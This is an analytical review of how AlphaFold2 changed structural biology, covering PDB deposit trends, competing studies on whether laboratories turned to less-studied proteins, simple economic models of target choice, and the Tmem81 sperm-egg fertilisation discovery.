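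Most of the growth over the past decade has come from cryo-EM. Crystallography levelled off at about 10,000 structures a year in 2015, six years before AlphaFold2's release, apart from a small peak during the pandemic (*Cryo-EM*). The number of cryo-EM structures released each year rose from 119 in 2013 to 412 in 2016, according to RCSB PDB, and to about 7,200 in 2025.

*Cryo-EM* describes the 7,200 as deposits, but the figure fits the number of structures made public that year. Cryo-EM is further along when structures are counted by date of deposit. RCSB PDB's percentages imply about 9,500 cryo-EM deposits in 2025, compared with 11,100 from crystallography. In the first quarter of 2026, cryo-EM overtook crystallography, with 54.5% of deposits against 44.5% (RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026)).

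*Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM* predicted that the two methods would have equal numbers of released structures in early 2025, which was too soon. *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* now expects their annual totals to match at the end of 2026 or during 2027. Since structures usually become public some months after deposit, the figures for early 2026 make the earlier end of that range more likely.

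Crystallographers deposited about 2,400 structures in that quarter, roughly 15% below their average quarterly rate in 2025. This could be the start of a decline, but a few large batches could also explain a difference of that size.

*Cryo-EM* reports that the number of deposited cryo-EM density maps used to double every 2.5 years, but that growth has recently become linear. The number now rises by the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate is falling.

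Cryo-EM's exponential growth probably ended around 2022. *Extending the reach of single-particle cryoEM* reports that the ratio of crystal structures to cryo-EM structures fell exponentially from 2014 until 2022, a period when crystallography was flat. The slowdown is hard to see in the totals of the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, which stores the maps. It held 10,000 maps in 2019 and passed 50,000 in 2025 (Persikova, 2026, *EMDB Surpasses 10,000 Entries in a Year*), close to the 53,000 or so that doubling every 2.5 years would have given. *EMICSS*, a 2025 paper on the data bank, still calls the growth exponential.

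*Cryo-EM* gives no cause for the slowdown, but it attributes the earlier growth to near-universal adoption of the method. Growth therefore most likely slowed because few laboratories were left to adopt it. The number of microscopes and trained staff may also limit output. The archives are another possible constraint. RCSB PDB (2026) describes flat funding and a fixed curation staff as a continuing problem, and Persikova mentions the strain on processing and peer review. Slow curation can delay a map's release, but it would not stop a laboratory from depositing one.

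Mohnen and Gans found that cryo-EM deposits rose for the proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted well. It therefore seems less likely that AlphaFold slowed cryo-EM by making some projects unnecessary.

### Researchers who build on AlphaFold2

A steady total could still conceal large gains for the laboratories that use predictions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, looked for such gains on behalf of the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research organisation. They treated researchers as building on AlphaFold2 from their first paper that cited it, directly or through a chain of other papers. These researchers then deposited more structures than comparable structural biologists:

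| Outcome after the first citation | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures deposited | 45% more | 27% more |
| Different proteins covered | 45% more | 32% more |
| First structures of a protein | 49% more | 44% more |

To make the comparison fair, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad bands on several characteristics and compares only those in the same bands. The characteristics included location, field, earlier publications and citations, and work on Covid-19.

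They then compared how much each group's output changed over time, which cancels out any lasting difference in skill or funding. Suppose researchers who build on AlphaFold2 go from 2 structures a year to 3.2, a rise of 60%, while their matches go from 4 to 4.4, a rise of 10%. Dividing 1.60 by 1.10 gives 1.45, so the estimated effect is 45%, even though the matches still deposit more structures.

A difference that arises at the same time as the first citation does not cancel out. A biologist who moves into structural work in 2022 may cite AlphaFold2 and deposit a first structure in the same paper, even if the prediction saved no work. The results show some sign of this, because individual researchers who cited AlphaFold2 only as background also deposited many more structures, although a background citation is poor evidence that they used it. Among laboratories, only those that cited it as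 a method deposited more, which fits a real effect better, but the type of citation was known for only about 37% of the citation links.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also looked at researchers who cited other prominent new methods in structural biology. Most of these groups showed no significant increase in deposits. This weakens the explanation that productive scientists simply take up whatever is new, but it doesn't remove the timing problem, because someone starting structural work has more reason to cite AlphaFold2 than a specialised method.

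The same researchers published only 2.5% more papers. A general gain in productivity would probably have raised papers and structures together, so some of the extra structures may come from a shift towards structural work or more structures per paper.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect, and that citations probably overstate how heavily researchers use AlphaFold2. Google DeepMind supported their study, and they thank two of the researchers who wrote *AlphaFold two years on* for comments. The Innovation Growth Lab says it kept control of the methods and editorial decisions, and it has published the code.

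Mohnen and Gans compared proteins instead of researchers, which avoided the problem of who chooses to cite AlphaFold2. They measured what fraction of each of 530,495 proteins AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence, and tracked the structures deposited before and after its release. They estimate that deposits rose by 41% for a protein predicted confidently along its whole length, after adjusting for other differences between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, such as how many relatives each has. But laboratories could have produced part of this rise by moving effort from poorly predicted to well-predicted proteins, without depositing more structures overall.

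These increases can be consistent with Hill and Stein's steady total. By Sun and colleagues' count, papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold2 had raised those teams' output by 45%, the total would be about 7% higher than without it, which would be hard to spot in quarterly counts. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's broader definition covers more people. If the people it covers produced half of all structures, the total would be 18% higher, and Hill and Stein would probably have noticed. Either the group that benefited was fairly small, or AlphaFold2 did not cause all of the 45% increase.

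### One step in a long pipeline

Even a perfect prediction leaves most of the laboratory work to do. A team still has to make and purify the protein, prepare crystals or frozen samples, and get time on an X-ray source or an electron microscope. Predictions help mainly at the end, in determining phases and building the model.

Failure is common throughout this process. The Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, tried to determine structures on an industrial scale. According to Mohnen and Gans, fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected reached the PDB, and each deposited structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. They put the cost of an ordinary structure at $100,000 to $300,000.

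The Initiative's success rate may be lower than a typical laboratory's. The Initiative chose many proteins from large families in which nobody had solved a structure, so it often had no structure of a close relative to work from. A laboratory studying one important protein may also persist longer. But a starting model is of little use to any project that never produces enough protein or a usable crystal.

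A simple calculation shows how little time one faster step can save. If a step takes up a share p of a project and then becomes instantaneous:

new duration = old duration × (1 − p)

largest possible rise in output = 1/(1 − p) − 1

A crystallography project might last 24 months, with 13 spent getting good crystals and 11 between data collection and deposit, which is Hill and Stein's median for that interval. If a prediction eliminated one month spent finding the phases, the project would take 23 months, and the same team could finish at most 4% more structures. If it also saved two months of model building, the project would take 21 months, and output could rise by 14%.

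The average time saved on phasing would be smaller still, because even before AlphaFold2 only about 5% of crystal structures needed experimental phasing. If predictions saved six months on each of those, the average saving across all projects would be 0.3 months, or little more than 1% of the 24 months. And if the microscope or X-ray source is already fully booked, saving time elsewhere may not increase output at all.

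This calculation leaves out projects that would otherwise have failed. For the Tle3 and Tli3 proteins, a prediction rescued data that had been unusable for six years. If laboratories abandoned 5 of every 100 crystal datasets for lack of phases, and predictions rescued 4 of those 5, finished structures would rise from 95 to 99, again about 4%. Nobody knows the real number of abandoned datasets. Crystallography's annual output has stayed near its 2015 level, so rescued projects have probably been few compared with the total.

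### Why laboratories still pay for experiments

The length of the pipeline explains why output did not surge, but not why a laboratory would spend $100,000 on a structure when it can download a prediction for free. Hill and Stein discuss several possible reasons.

Laboratories kept determining structures partly because experiments can answer questions that predictions leave open. A biologist may need to know what shape a protein takes with a particular drug or partner bound, and an experiment can reproduce those conditions. Confident predictions also contain errors, which is another reason to measure, especially where the exact position of a side chain matters.

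Mohnen and Gans's results support this explanation. For well-predicted proteins, deposits showing new conformations or bound molecules rose sharply. Deposits that mainly extended or refined the basic fold rose less, and that estimate is less certain. One would expect this pattern if laboratories use the predicted fold as a starting point for studying what it doesn't show. Predictions reduce the value of measuring the fold again, but they make it easier to study the protein in other states.

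Another possibility is that structural biologists keep doing the work they were trained for, even where it has become less useful. Many have tenure, so they can continue for years without changing direction. Hill and Stein count the steady number of papers in top journals as some evidence against this, but it is fairly weak because the reviewers are often structural biologists too. Mohnen and Gans found more follow-up structures from laboratories that had not worked on those proteins before. Laboratories were therefore willing to change subjects, but they may have been just as attached to their methods.

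Trust may also lag behind accuracy. Crystallographers quickly accepted predictions as starting models, but this required little trust, since a bad model usually doesn't fit the diffraction data. Basing a drug project on a prediction alone requires much more. Errors in confident predictions justify some caution, so trust is lagging only if researchers reject predictions that are accurate enough for their purpose.

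*Cryo-EM* argues that experiments will remain necessary, at least in the near future, because checking models matters more when plausible ones are easy to generate. The argument is reasonable, though it comes from specialists in an experimental method. They also want cryo-EM to become much faster, partly to supply training data for better prediction models.

The available evidence favours unanswered questions as the main reason, but it can't rule out the others. They lead to different expectations about what happens next:

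| Main reason for continued experiments | What later data should show |
|---|---|
| Predictions leave questions open | Laboratories stop measuring a type of structure soon after models can predict it reliably |
| Specialists keep to their training | Deposits continue, but other biologists use the new structures less, and young laboratories change faster than established ones |
| Trust lags behind accuracy | Experiments that only confirm confident predictions decline gradually, even if the models do not improve |

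Structures of proteins with drugs bound would make a good test, because AlphaFold 3 and its successors can now predict many of them. But Hill and Stein's series ends two months before the AlphaFold 3 paper, and the PDB's overall totals for 2025 and 2026 don't count these structures separately.

A more direct test would be to give a random half of laboratories about to begin an experiment an independent check of the relevant prediction. If laboratories were doing experiments because they didn't trust the predictions, some of those whose prediction passed the check would cancel. Researchers could ask those that went ahead anyway what they expected to learn, and later see whether anyone used the results.

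## Whether structural biologists turned to less-studied proteins

Laboratories kept up their total output after 2021, but they may have changed which proteins they worked on. AlphaFold2 could have encouraged work on less-studied proteins, since a free starting model makes an unfamiliar protein less risky to take on. But it learned from proteins that laboratories had already solved, so it might also have drawn them back to familiar ones.

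Four studies from 2026 used the PDB to examine whether structural biologists turned to less-studied proteins, and they reached different conclusions. Sun and colleagues find that a long decline in the share of novel targets stopped after AlphaFold2's release. Mohnen and Gans find more work on proteins that already had a structure, but no rise in first structures. Hill and Stein find that AlphaFold2's prediction confidence was about the same for the proteins laboratories chose after its release as for those they chose before. They contrast this with Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026), which, by their summary, found a move away from the best-predicted proteins.

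| Study | Unit counted | What counts as new or less studied | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A project: everything one team deposits on one day | No similar protein (70% of the sequence shared) in the PDB until the past year | The trend before and after release |
| Mohnen and Gans | One protein in one year | The first structure of a protein, of its sequence family or of a fold | Well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, before and after release |
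| Hill and Stein | One structure | No direct measure; they use the average pLDDT of the matching prediction | The average before and after release |
| Qian | Groups of proteins within narrow classes | No direct measure; Qian uses an average pLDDT above or below 90 | Very well predicted proteins and others of the same class |

### The share of projects on new proteins

Sun and colleagues sort proteins into clusters that share at least 70% of their sequence. They call a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same cluster more than a year earlier. The year allows for the time a project takes, so two teams working on the same new protein can both get credit for novelty. Structures deposited together split the weight of one project equally, so a laboratory that deposits one structure of a new protein with nine of a familiar one gets a novelty score of 10%.

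Before AlphaFold2, the novel share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it was flat, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than the old trend would have predicted. Nearly all of this estimated gain comes from the decline stopping rather than from a rise in novelty, since a fall of 1.2 points a year would have added up to 4.2 points over three and a half years.

The main threat to this result is that the decline might have stopped anyway. Part of the decline may have come from the end of the Protein Structure Initiative in 2017, since that programme deliberately chose proteins from unsolved families. Its closure could lower the novel share only once, so a straight line fitted through that period would predict too steep a decline afterwards. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratories were resuming normal work after the pandemic, and that other AI tools for proteins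 appeared around the same time.

Two further results make a coincidence less likely. The decline stopped mainly in clusters that AlphaFold2 predicts with a pLDDT of at least 70, and the rest changed little. A general recovery after the pandemic should have affected both. Papers citing AlphaFold2 also studied 38.3% more novel proteins than other papers from the same period, while papers that did not cite it showed no detectable change in trend.

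The comparison by citation is the weaker of these results, because people studying a protein with no relative of known structure have more use for a prediction, and so are more likely to cite AlphaFold2, even if they would have chosen that protein anyway. The same problem affects the statement in Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* that AlphaFold2 users more often submit structures unlike known ones.

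Citing papers are probably also too few to explain all 4.4 points. They accounted for about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024, so choosing novel proteins at a 38.3% higher rate than other papers raises the overall rate by only about 8%. For an 8% increase to equal 4.4 points, the other papers would have to choose novel proteins 56% of the time. The true rate is probably lower, because at least half of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample had a public relative that shared 95% or more of their sequence. Either some teams used predictions without citing them, or something besides AlphaFold2 also slowed the decline.

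Sun and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly laboratories spread their work across clusters. It is 0 if every cluster receives the same number of structures and close to 1 if a few receive nearly all of them. The coefficient had been rising before 2021 and then levelled off. This fits the first result but isn't independent of it, since both come from the same deposits.

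### First structures and repeat structures

Mohnen and Gans followed proteins that were already in Swiss-Prot before 2017, counting the structures released for each one every year until 2025. They measured how useful AlphaFold2 was for a protein by its coverage, the fraction of residues with a pLDDT of at least 70. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected structures) = protein term + year term + β × (after release × coverage) + controls

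The protein term accounts for lasting differences between proteins, and the year term for changes that affect all of them. The controls let the trend after release vary with characteristics such as length, family size, links to disease and the number of earlier structures. For proteins that already had a structure before 2017, β is 0.494, so going from no coverage to full coverage raises the rate of follow-up structures by about 64% (e^0.494 ≈ 1.64). Few proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing the best- and worst-covered quarters is more realistic. The difference between them is 21%.

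Proteins did not receive their first experimental structures at a higher rate after AlphaFold2. Among the 507,917 proteins without a structure before 2017, about 0.2% a year received one. The estimate for full coverage is 31% below that rate, but Mohnen and Gans don't attribute the whole drop to AlphaFold2, because they also found a drop when they repeated the test as though AlphaFold2 had come out in 2016.

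They then looked at how far each unsolved protein lay from the nearest solved one on a tree of similar sequences. A link between two clusters that share 40% of their sequence has a length of 0.6, and a link between clusters with no detectable similarity has a length of 1. The estimated effect of full coverage on the yearly chance of a first structure, in percentage points, is:

effect = 0.4 − 0.4 × distance

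The effect is positive for proteins close to a solved one, falls to zero at a distance of about 1, and is negative beyond that. More than half of the unsolved proteins are beyond that distance. The remaining first structures were therefore of proteins closer than before to ones that laboratories had already solved.

The estimates for particular kinds of structure show a similar divide:

| Kind of structure | Estimated change with full coverage |
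|---|---|
| New shape of a protein | +41% |
| Protein with a biologically relevant molecule bound | +22% |
| Repeat measurement that adds no new information | +176% |
| First structure in a cluster sharing 50% of its sequence | −49% |
| New fold | −62% |

The data are compatible with a figure for repeat measurements anywhere from about 7% to 600%. Mohnen and Gans can't tell whether these experiments checked important predictions or merely repeated easy work. New folds, which they define as structures with a TM-score below 0.5 against everything already in the PDB, make up only 1.5% of the deposits in their data. A 62% fall in such a small group would barely affect the archive's total.

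The main threat to these estimates is that AlphaFold2 predicts proteins with many known relatives most accurately, and interest in those proteins might have changed after 2021 for other reasons. The controls reduce this risk but can't rule it out.

### How well AlphaFold2 predicts the chosen proteins

Hill and Stein matched 52,277 experimental structures to AlphaFold2's predictions and found that the average pLDDT, AlphaFold2's confidence score, fell by only one point after July 2021. The standard deviation between structures is more than ten points. The average should have fallen further if biologists had moved away from proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well.

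This is good evidence against a large move towards badly predicted proteins, but very weak evidence about novelty. In Swiss-Prot, the average pLDDT is 87.8 for proteins that had a structure before AlphaFold2's release and 87.5 for those that did not, so moving a tenth of all experiments from one group to the other would change the overall average by only about 0.03 points.

The average can also stay nearly the same when a minority of projects switch to different proteins. If 5% of projects moved from proteins with a pLDDT of 93 to ones with a pLDDT of 73, the average would fall by one point.

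Qian looked for such changes within narrow classes of protein. According to Hill and Stein, he found that biologists moved away from proteins with an average pLDDT above 90, especially those whose structures few other researchers need.

The overall average can stay the same even when the average within each class changes. Suppose half of all projects study enzymes with an average pLDDT of 92, and half study receptors with an average of 80, so the overall average is 86. Researchers then choose proteins that score three points lower in both classes, while the enzymes' share of projects grows to 75%. The new average is 0.75 × 89 + 0.25 × 77, which is again 86.

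Mohnen and Gans describe Qian's result as a fall in crystallography of proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicts very confidently. The main reason to doubt that AlphaFold2 caused the fall is that laboratories may have been running out of easy targets before 2021. These proteins are often rigid, which tends to make them easier to crystallise, so laboratories probably solved many of them early. Qian's comparison is convincing only if work on these proteins wasn't already declining relative to others in their class.

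### One set of deposits, two verdicts

The studies can reach opposite conclusions from the same deposits. In a hypothetical example, each deposit is a separate project, AlphaFold2 predicts all the example's proteins well, and the number of deposits of poorly predicted proteins doesn't change.

| Protein studied | Before AlphaFold2 | After AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|---|
| No solved relative sharing 50% of its sequence | 3 | 1 |
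| Closest solved relative shares 60% | 1 | 5 |
| Closest solved relative shares 90% | 2 | 0 |
| Already solved | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 24 |

The top two rows are novel by Sun and colleagues' measure. The novel share rises from 4 in 20 (20%) to 6 in 24 (25%), so research has broadened.

By Mohnen and Gans's measures, research has deepened. The number of structures of already solved proteins rose from 14 to 18, while the number of first structures stayed at six. The number of structures that were the first in a 50% cluster fell from three to one. The new targets are proteins with a moderately close relative. Sun and colleagues count these as novel, but on Mohnen and Gans's tree they are fairly close to proteins already studied.

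The choice of cut-off probably isn't the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues report similar results with other thresholds.

### Which findings can be true together

Hill and Stein's result is compatible with either broadening or deepening, because solved and unsolved proteins have almost the same average pLDDT. It is also compatible with Qian's result if the shift within classes was small or other changes offset it.

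The results of Mohnen and Gans and of Sun and colleagues are harder to reconcile. One difference is that Mohnen and Gans measure a relative effect. Their year term removes any change that affected all proteins, so their estimates can't show whether the field as a whole broadened. In their raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. They attribute this to cryo-EM, which was making large proteins and membrane proteins easier to study for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold2.

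The two studies also cover different proteins. Mohnen and Gans use only sequences entered in Swiss-Prot before 2017, and Swiss-Prot contains only about 0.2% of the sequences in UniProt. Their data therefore exclude a bacterial enzyme discovered in 2020, which Sun and colleagues could count as a novel target. Mohnen and Gans could miss some work on less-studied proteins as a result, because newly discovered proteins are less likely to have a relative with a solved structure.

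The most direct conflict concerns well-predicted proteins. Sun and colleagues find that the decline in novelty stopped mainly among these proteins, while Mohnen and Gans find fewer first structures in a cluster where coverage is high. Both can be right, because the first result is the share of work that is novel and the second is a count of first structures. For example, laboratories might run 1,000 projects on well-predicted proteins, 300 of them novel, both before and after AlphaFold2, while projects on poorly predicted proteins rise from 100 to 200 and novel ones among them from 40 to 70. The novel share would then hold steady at 30% for well-predicted proteins and fall from 40% to 35% for poorly predicted ones. But the number of novel projects would rise by 75% for poorly predicted proteins and stay the same for well-predicted ones, so comparing counts would make high coverage appear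 to reduce novelty.

Qian's finding also seems to contradict the 64% rise in follow-up structures for well-predicted proteins. The two could both hold if work moved from poorly predicted proteins to usefully predicted ones and away from the very best predicted, because Mohnen and Gans's coverage measure treats residues with pLDDT scores of 75 and 95 alike. However, Mohnen and Gans found the same pattern with other thresholds, which weakens this explanation. The experimental method may explain more. They estimate that full coverage raised cryo-EM deposits by 68%, while their estimate for crystallography, a rise of 34%, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Crystallography could therefore have fallen among only the best-predicted proteins without contradicting their estimate.

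Sun and colleagues argue that AlphaFold2 helped push research towards less familiar proteins, while Mohnen and Gans argue that it pulled research towards familiar ones. These broad interpretations can't both be right. Taken together, the results fit best with a modest shift towards less familiar proteins that stopped well short of the most remote ones. Biologists probably took on more proteins without a close relative whose structure had been solved, while also doing much more work on familiar proteins. To test this, researchers could calculate both measures of novelty for the same set of proteins, using several similarity thresholds and reporting counts as well as shares.

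### Where a prediction raises the chance of success

Sun and colleagues offer a simple theory of why an AI tool might push research outwards even though it learned from past work. A researcher can choose only one project. Each possible target lies at some distance z from existing knowledge, and a larger z means that less is known about its relatives. The researcher chooses the target with the highest expected payoff:

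payoff = chance of success × value of success − cost

The theory depends on how much the tool improves the researcher's estimate of that chance at each distance:

r(z) = chance of success with AI / chance of success without AI

If the tool's benefit, r(z), rises with distance from familiar targets, the tool shifts effort towards unfamiliar ones, but if the benefit falls with distance, it makes familiar targets even more attractive.

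For example, suppose every project costs 2 units. A familiar target is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of success, and a remote one is worth 30 and has a 10% chance. Two different tools would then affect the choice as follows:

| Situation | Payoff of familiar target | Payoff of remote target |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1 |
| Tool with r = 1.1 near and r = 2 far | 3.5 | 4 |
| Tool with r = 1.6 near and r = 1.2 far | 6 | 1.6 |

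Both tools improve the chances of both projects, but only the first changes which one the researcher chooses. Even doubling a project's chance of success may not change that choice if the original chance was very small.

Sun and colleagues say that some tools favour familiar targets. Molecular replacement with experimental models, for example, works best when a close relative of the target has a known structure. They argue that AlphaFold2 favours unfamiliar targets instead. In crystallography, the use of molecular replacement rose most for proteins without a detectable relative in the PDB, which supports their argument.

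But this advantage probably doesn't extend to the most distant proteins. AlphaFold2 doesn't need a solved relative, but it does need related sequences. Mohnen and Gans find that coverage rises strongly with the number of related sequences and is almost unrelated to a protein's distance from the nearest solved one, though it is lower for the most remote proteins. AlphaFold2 could greatly improve the chance of success for a protein with thousands of known relatives but no solved structure among them, while r(z) would stay close to 1 for a protein with hardly any relatives. The ratio may therefore rise with distance and then fall, which would encourage work at moderate distances.

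A prediction can also reduce the value of an experiment, an effect not included in r(z). In the example, the tool that helps most with remote targets raises the remote project's payoff to 4. If the prediction already shows the protein's fold, the experimental structure may be worth 15 instead of 30. The payoff then falls to 0.2 × 15 − 2 = 1, and the researcher returns to the familiar target.

### Structures that later models would need

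Mohnen and Gans's theory starts from this loss of value. In their theory, predictions also make follow-up experiments cheaper, so laboratories have less reason to solve a remote protein's structure for the first time and more reason to return to a known one.

A laboratory's choice also affects people who later train AI models on its data. Mohnen and Gans write the laboratory's current payoff as π and the value of the new data to later models as τ. The laboratory, or whoever funds it, takes account of only a fraction θ of that later value:

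payoff that guides the laboratory = π + θτ

payoff to society = π + τ

The difference, (1 − θ)τ, is a benefit for which nobody rewards the laboratory. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. The following invented numbers, with θ = 0.1, show how a prediction tool could make it matter more:

| Payoff | Remote first structure | Follow-up with a drug bound |
|---|---|---|
| π before the tool | 6 | 5 |
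| π after the tool | 4 | 6 |
| τ, the value to later models | 5 | 2 |
| Payoff that guides the laboratory, before | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Payoff that guides the laboratory, after | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| Payoff to society, after | 9 | 8 |

The laboratory switches from the remote protein to the follow-up after the tool arrives, although society would gain more from the remote protein both before and after. This could happen even if the total number of structures rises.

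In Mohnen and Gans's theory, whether later models will perform worse depends on τ, which they don't estimate, and they stress that follow-up structures are valuable training data too. AlphaFold 3's developers seem to have had too few examples of drug binding, so the extra structures of bound molecules may be what newer models need. New folds may also matter less than the theory suggests, since the version of OpenFold trained only on helices could still predict sheets. But those predictions were only rough, and experiments on proteins with few known relatives would still give a model the most new information.

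Mohnen and Gans suggest that funders could reward remote structures through research consortia, targeted grants, prizes or contracts to produce data. The Protein Structure Initiative was an early attempt, though few of the proteins it chose reached the PDB. A new programme could use predictions to avoid proteins unlikely to yield a structure, but it would then tend to select proteins that AlphaFold2 already predicts well.

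## Effects on wider biology and early drug discovery

Most biologists and drug developers who use protein structures never determine one themselves. Before July 2021, they had no experimental structure for most proteins, so AlphaFold's predictions could have changed what they studied as well as how they studied it.

### Solved and unsolved proteins

Hill and Stein looked for such a change in 546,646 Swiss-Prot proteins that have an AlphaFold prediction. Before the release, 43,855 of them (8%) already had an experimental structure, either of the protein itself or of one with a virtually identical sequence. A prediction added little to what biologists knew about these solved proteins, but for many of the other 502,791 it was the first structural information available. If structures help biologists, research on unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021 than research on solved ones.

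To measure research on each protein, Hill and Stein counted the papers that Swiss-Prot's curators had linked to it. The curators keep papers that focus on the protein, offer strong evidence and add something new. Hill and Stein left out papers about structures, since these mostly come from structural biologists.

The comparison assumes that, without AlphaFold, research on solved and unsolved proteins would have changed by the same percentage. It does not require both groups to have started with the same amount of research. From 2017 to 2020, the average solved protein had 4.8 papers and the average unsolved one had 0.55. Research on the two groups followed similar trends in those years, which supports the assumption but can't show that the trends would have stayed similar.

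After 2021, research on proteins with unsolved structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on those with solved structures. The estimate is 16% if a paper on several proteins counts in full for each, 22% if it is divided equally among them, and 25% if only papers on a single protein count. By 2024 the difference had grown to between 35% and 40%.

The number of papers actually fell in both groups. With shared papers divided equally, the estimates imply that the yearly count after 2021 was 0.608 times its earlier level for solved proteins and 0.744 times for unsolved ones:

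relative change = 0.744 / 0.608 − 1 ≈ 22%

Biologists are unlikely to have cut their output that much, and the curators had probably not yet added many of the recent papers. This could bias the counts, because curators might add papers on little-known proteins sooner, or reject more papers on famous proteins as redundant. If either habit affected recent papers more than old ones, it could produce a relative rise in papers on little-known proteins without any change in research. Similar trends before 2021 can't rule this out.

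The result is less sensitive to the definition of "solved". When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if any protein sharing 30% of its sequence had a structure, the rise shrank to between 7% and 17%. Some shrinkage is expected, since the broader definition moves proteins that gained from a prediction into the comparison group.

They also made a comparison using only unsolved proteins. The AlphaFold Database leaves out very short chains, so they compared proteins of 10 to 50 residues that had a prediction with those that didn't. Research on the predicted ones grew far more, but the estimate for 2024 is compatible with anything from a twofold to a 200-fold relative increase. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the main result but provides almost no information about its size.

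Papers on what proteins do in cells, about half of the total, increased first, by 16% in relative terms. Papers on disease, gene expression, sequences and interactions between proteins began to increase later, from about 2023, but by 2024 their relative increases were 60% to 100%. Only papers on phenotypes, the visible effects of changing a gene, showed no significant change.

### Whether AlphaFold caused the shift

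Something other than AlphaFold could have drawn biologists to unsolved proteins around 2021, so Hill and Stein checked which papers cited at least one of the three main AlphaFold publications. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins did so about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. A cause unrelated to AlphaFold would not obviously produce that gap.

But the citations are too few to account for the size of the shift. Only about 2% of protein papers from 2024 cited AlphaFold, which puts the share among papers on unsolved proteins at 3% or less. Even if none of the citing papers would have existed without AlphaFold, the relative rise would still be more than 30% without them. Either most biologists who used a prediction did not cite it, or AlphaFold was not the only cause. Uncited use is plausible because UniProt shows the predictions on its pages, and Hill and Stein also suspect that many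 users ignore the request to cite.

Sun and colleagues reached a similar result without relying on curators. They used PubTator3, a text-mining system that recognises genes in titles and abstracts, to link 2.89 million papers from 2015 to 2025 with the genes they mention. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify 248,191 papers that had probably used structural knowledge, and checked its classifications against a hand-labelled sample.

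Among these papers, the share of work on genes with no experimental structure stopped falling in 2021. By 2025 the share was 5.58 percentage points above the old trend, a gain of 21.7% over its level before AlphaFold2. Compared with papers that did not use structures, the gain was 5.22 points.

Sun and colleagues also looked at neglected human genes. An earlier study had estimated how much research each gene should attract, given its chemical, physical and biological features, and identified 6,981 of 15,056 human genes as potentially understudied. These genes' share of the structure-using papers had also been falling, but it levelled off after 2021. The estimated gain is 3.24 percentage points, or 29.0% relative to 2020.

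Part of these gains may come from biologists who kept studying the same genes. Before AlphaFold2, a paper on a gene without a structure had little structural knowledge to use, so it would rarely have entered the sample. Suppose 26 of 100 structure-using papers concern such genes, and eight more teams already studying such genes then add AlphaFold2 predictions to their papers. The share rises from 26% to about 31% (34 of 108). The comparison group doesn't correct for this, because adding a predicted structure moves those eight papers out of it.

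Hill and Stein's count avoids this problem because it includes papers whether or not they use a structure, and the text mining avoids slow or selective curation. The two studies therefore support each other on the direction of the change. A real shift towards less-studied proteins is likely, though its size is much less certain. The evidence for this shift is more consistent than the evidence on structural biologists' own choices.

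### How a prediction led to Tmem81

A discovery about fertilisation shows what biologists can do with a prediction and how much work remains afterwards. Before a sperm and an egg can fuse, proteins on their surfaces have to recognise each other. Genetic studies had identified many of the proteins involved, but biologists had confirmed direct binding for only one pair, Izumo1 on mammalian sperm and Juno on the egg, according to IMP's *Beginning of life* (2024). IMP is a research institute in Vienna, where Andrea Pauli's group studies fertilisation in zebrafish. Fish eggs carry a different protein, Bouncer, and nobody knew what it bound to on the sperm.

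Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2023), in *A conserved fertilization complex of Izumo1, Spaca6, and Tmem81 mediates sperm-egg interaction*, describe a computer search for partners of four sperm proteins already linked to fertility. They paired each protein with about 1,400 proteins made in the zebrafish testis, for a total of roughly 5,600 pairs. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each pair might fit together and gave each prediction a confidence score.

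Two of the best-scoring pairs matched Izumo1 with Spaca6 and with Tmem81. The Spaca6 match was a surprise because the human versions of the two proteins had not appeared to bind each other in a test tube. Nobody had studied Tmem81. The program also predicted with high confidence that all three proteins would form a single complex, in mice as well as fish. The group had separately found Tmem81 in a search for distant relatives of Spaca6, so the prediction was not the only clue to its involvement.

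Male fish and mice without the Tmem81 gene grew up normally but were sterile, while females without it were fertile. Restoring the gene in the testis made the males fertile. Fish sperm without Tmem81 reached the egg but did not stick to it, while mouse sperm stuck to the egg but did not fuse with it.

Two findings support the idea that the three proteins form a complex, which sterility alone would not show. In fish sperm that lacked any one of them, the other two fell below 10% of their normal level or disappeared, as often happens to proteins that lose their partners. When Deneke and colleagues used a chemical tag to pull Tmem81 out of sperm, Izumo1 and Spaca6 came with it, and tagging Izumo1 brought out the other two. The result held in comparison with a control protein from the same membrane.

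The preprint only predicted the link to the egg, with Bouncer fitting into a cleft between Izumo1 and Spaca6. The final paper, *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (2024), tested this prediction by putting the sperm proteins on cultured human cells. Bouncer bound to the cells only if they had both Izumo1 and Spaca6. The group also altered residues where the three sperm proteins were predicted to touch, and concluded from the fish's fertilisation rates that the complex must form for males to be fertile. They also extracted the human versions of the three proteins together from cells.

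*Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse*, from another group, used AlphaFold alone to propose a five-protein complex that included TMEM81 and two egg proteins. Its published reviews list the lack of experimental validation as its weakness and point to the Vienna group's experiments. The details in mammals are still open. *Sperm surface protein disulfide isomerase ERp57 is crucial for mammalian fertilization* (2026) says only that recent experiments "suggest" the human complex, and describes what follows the first contact between Izumo1 and Juno as largely unresolved.

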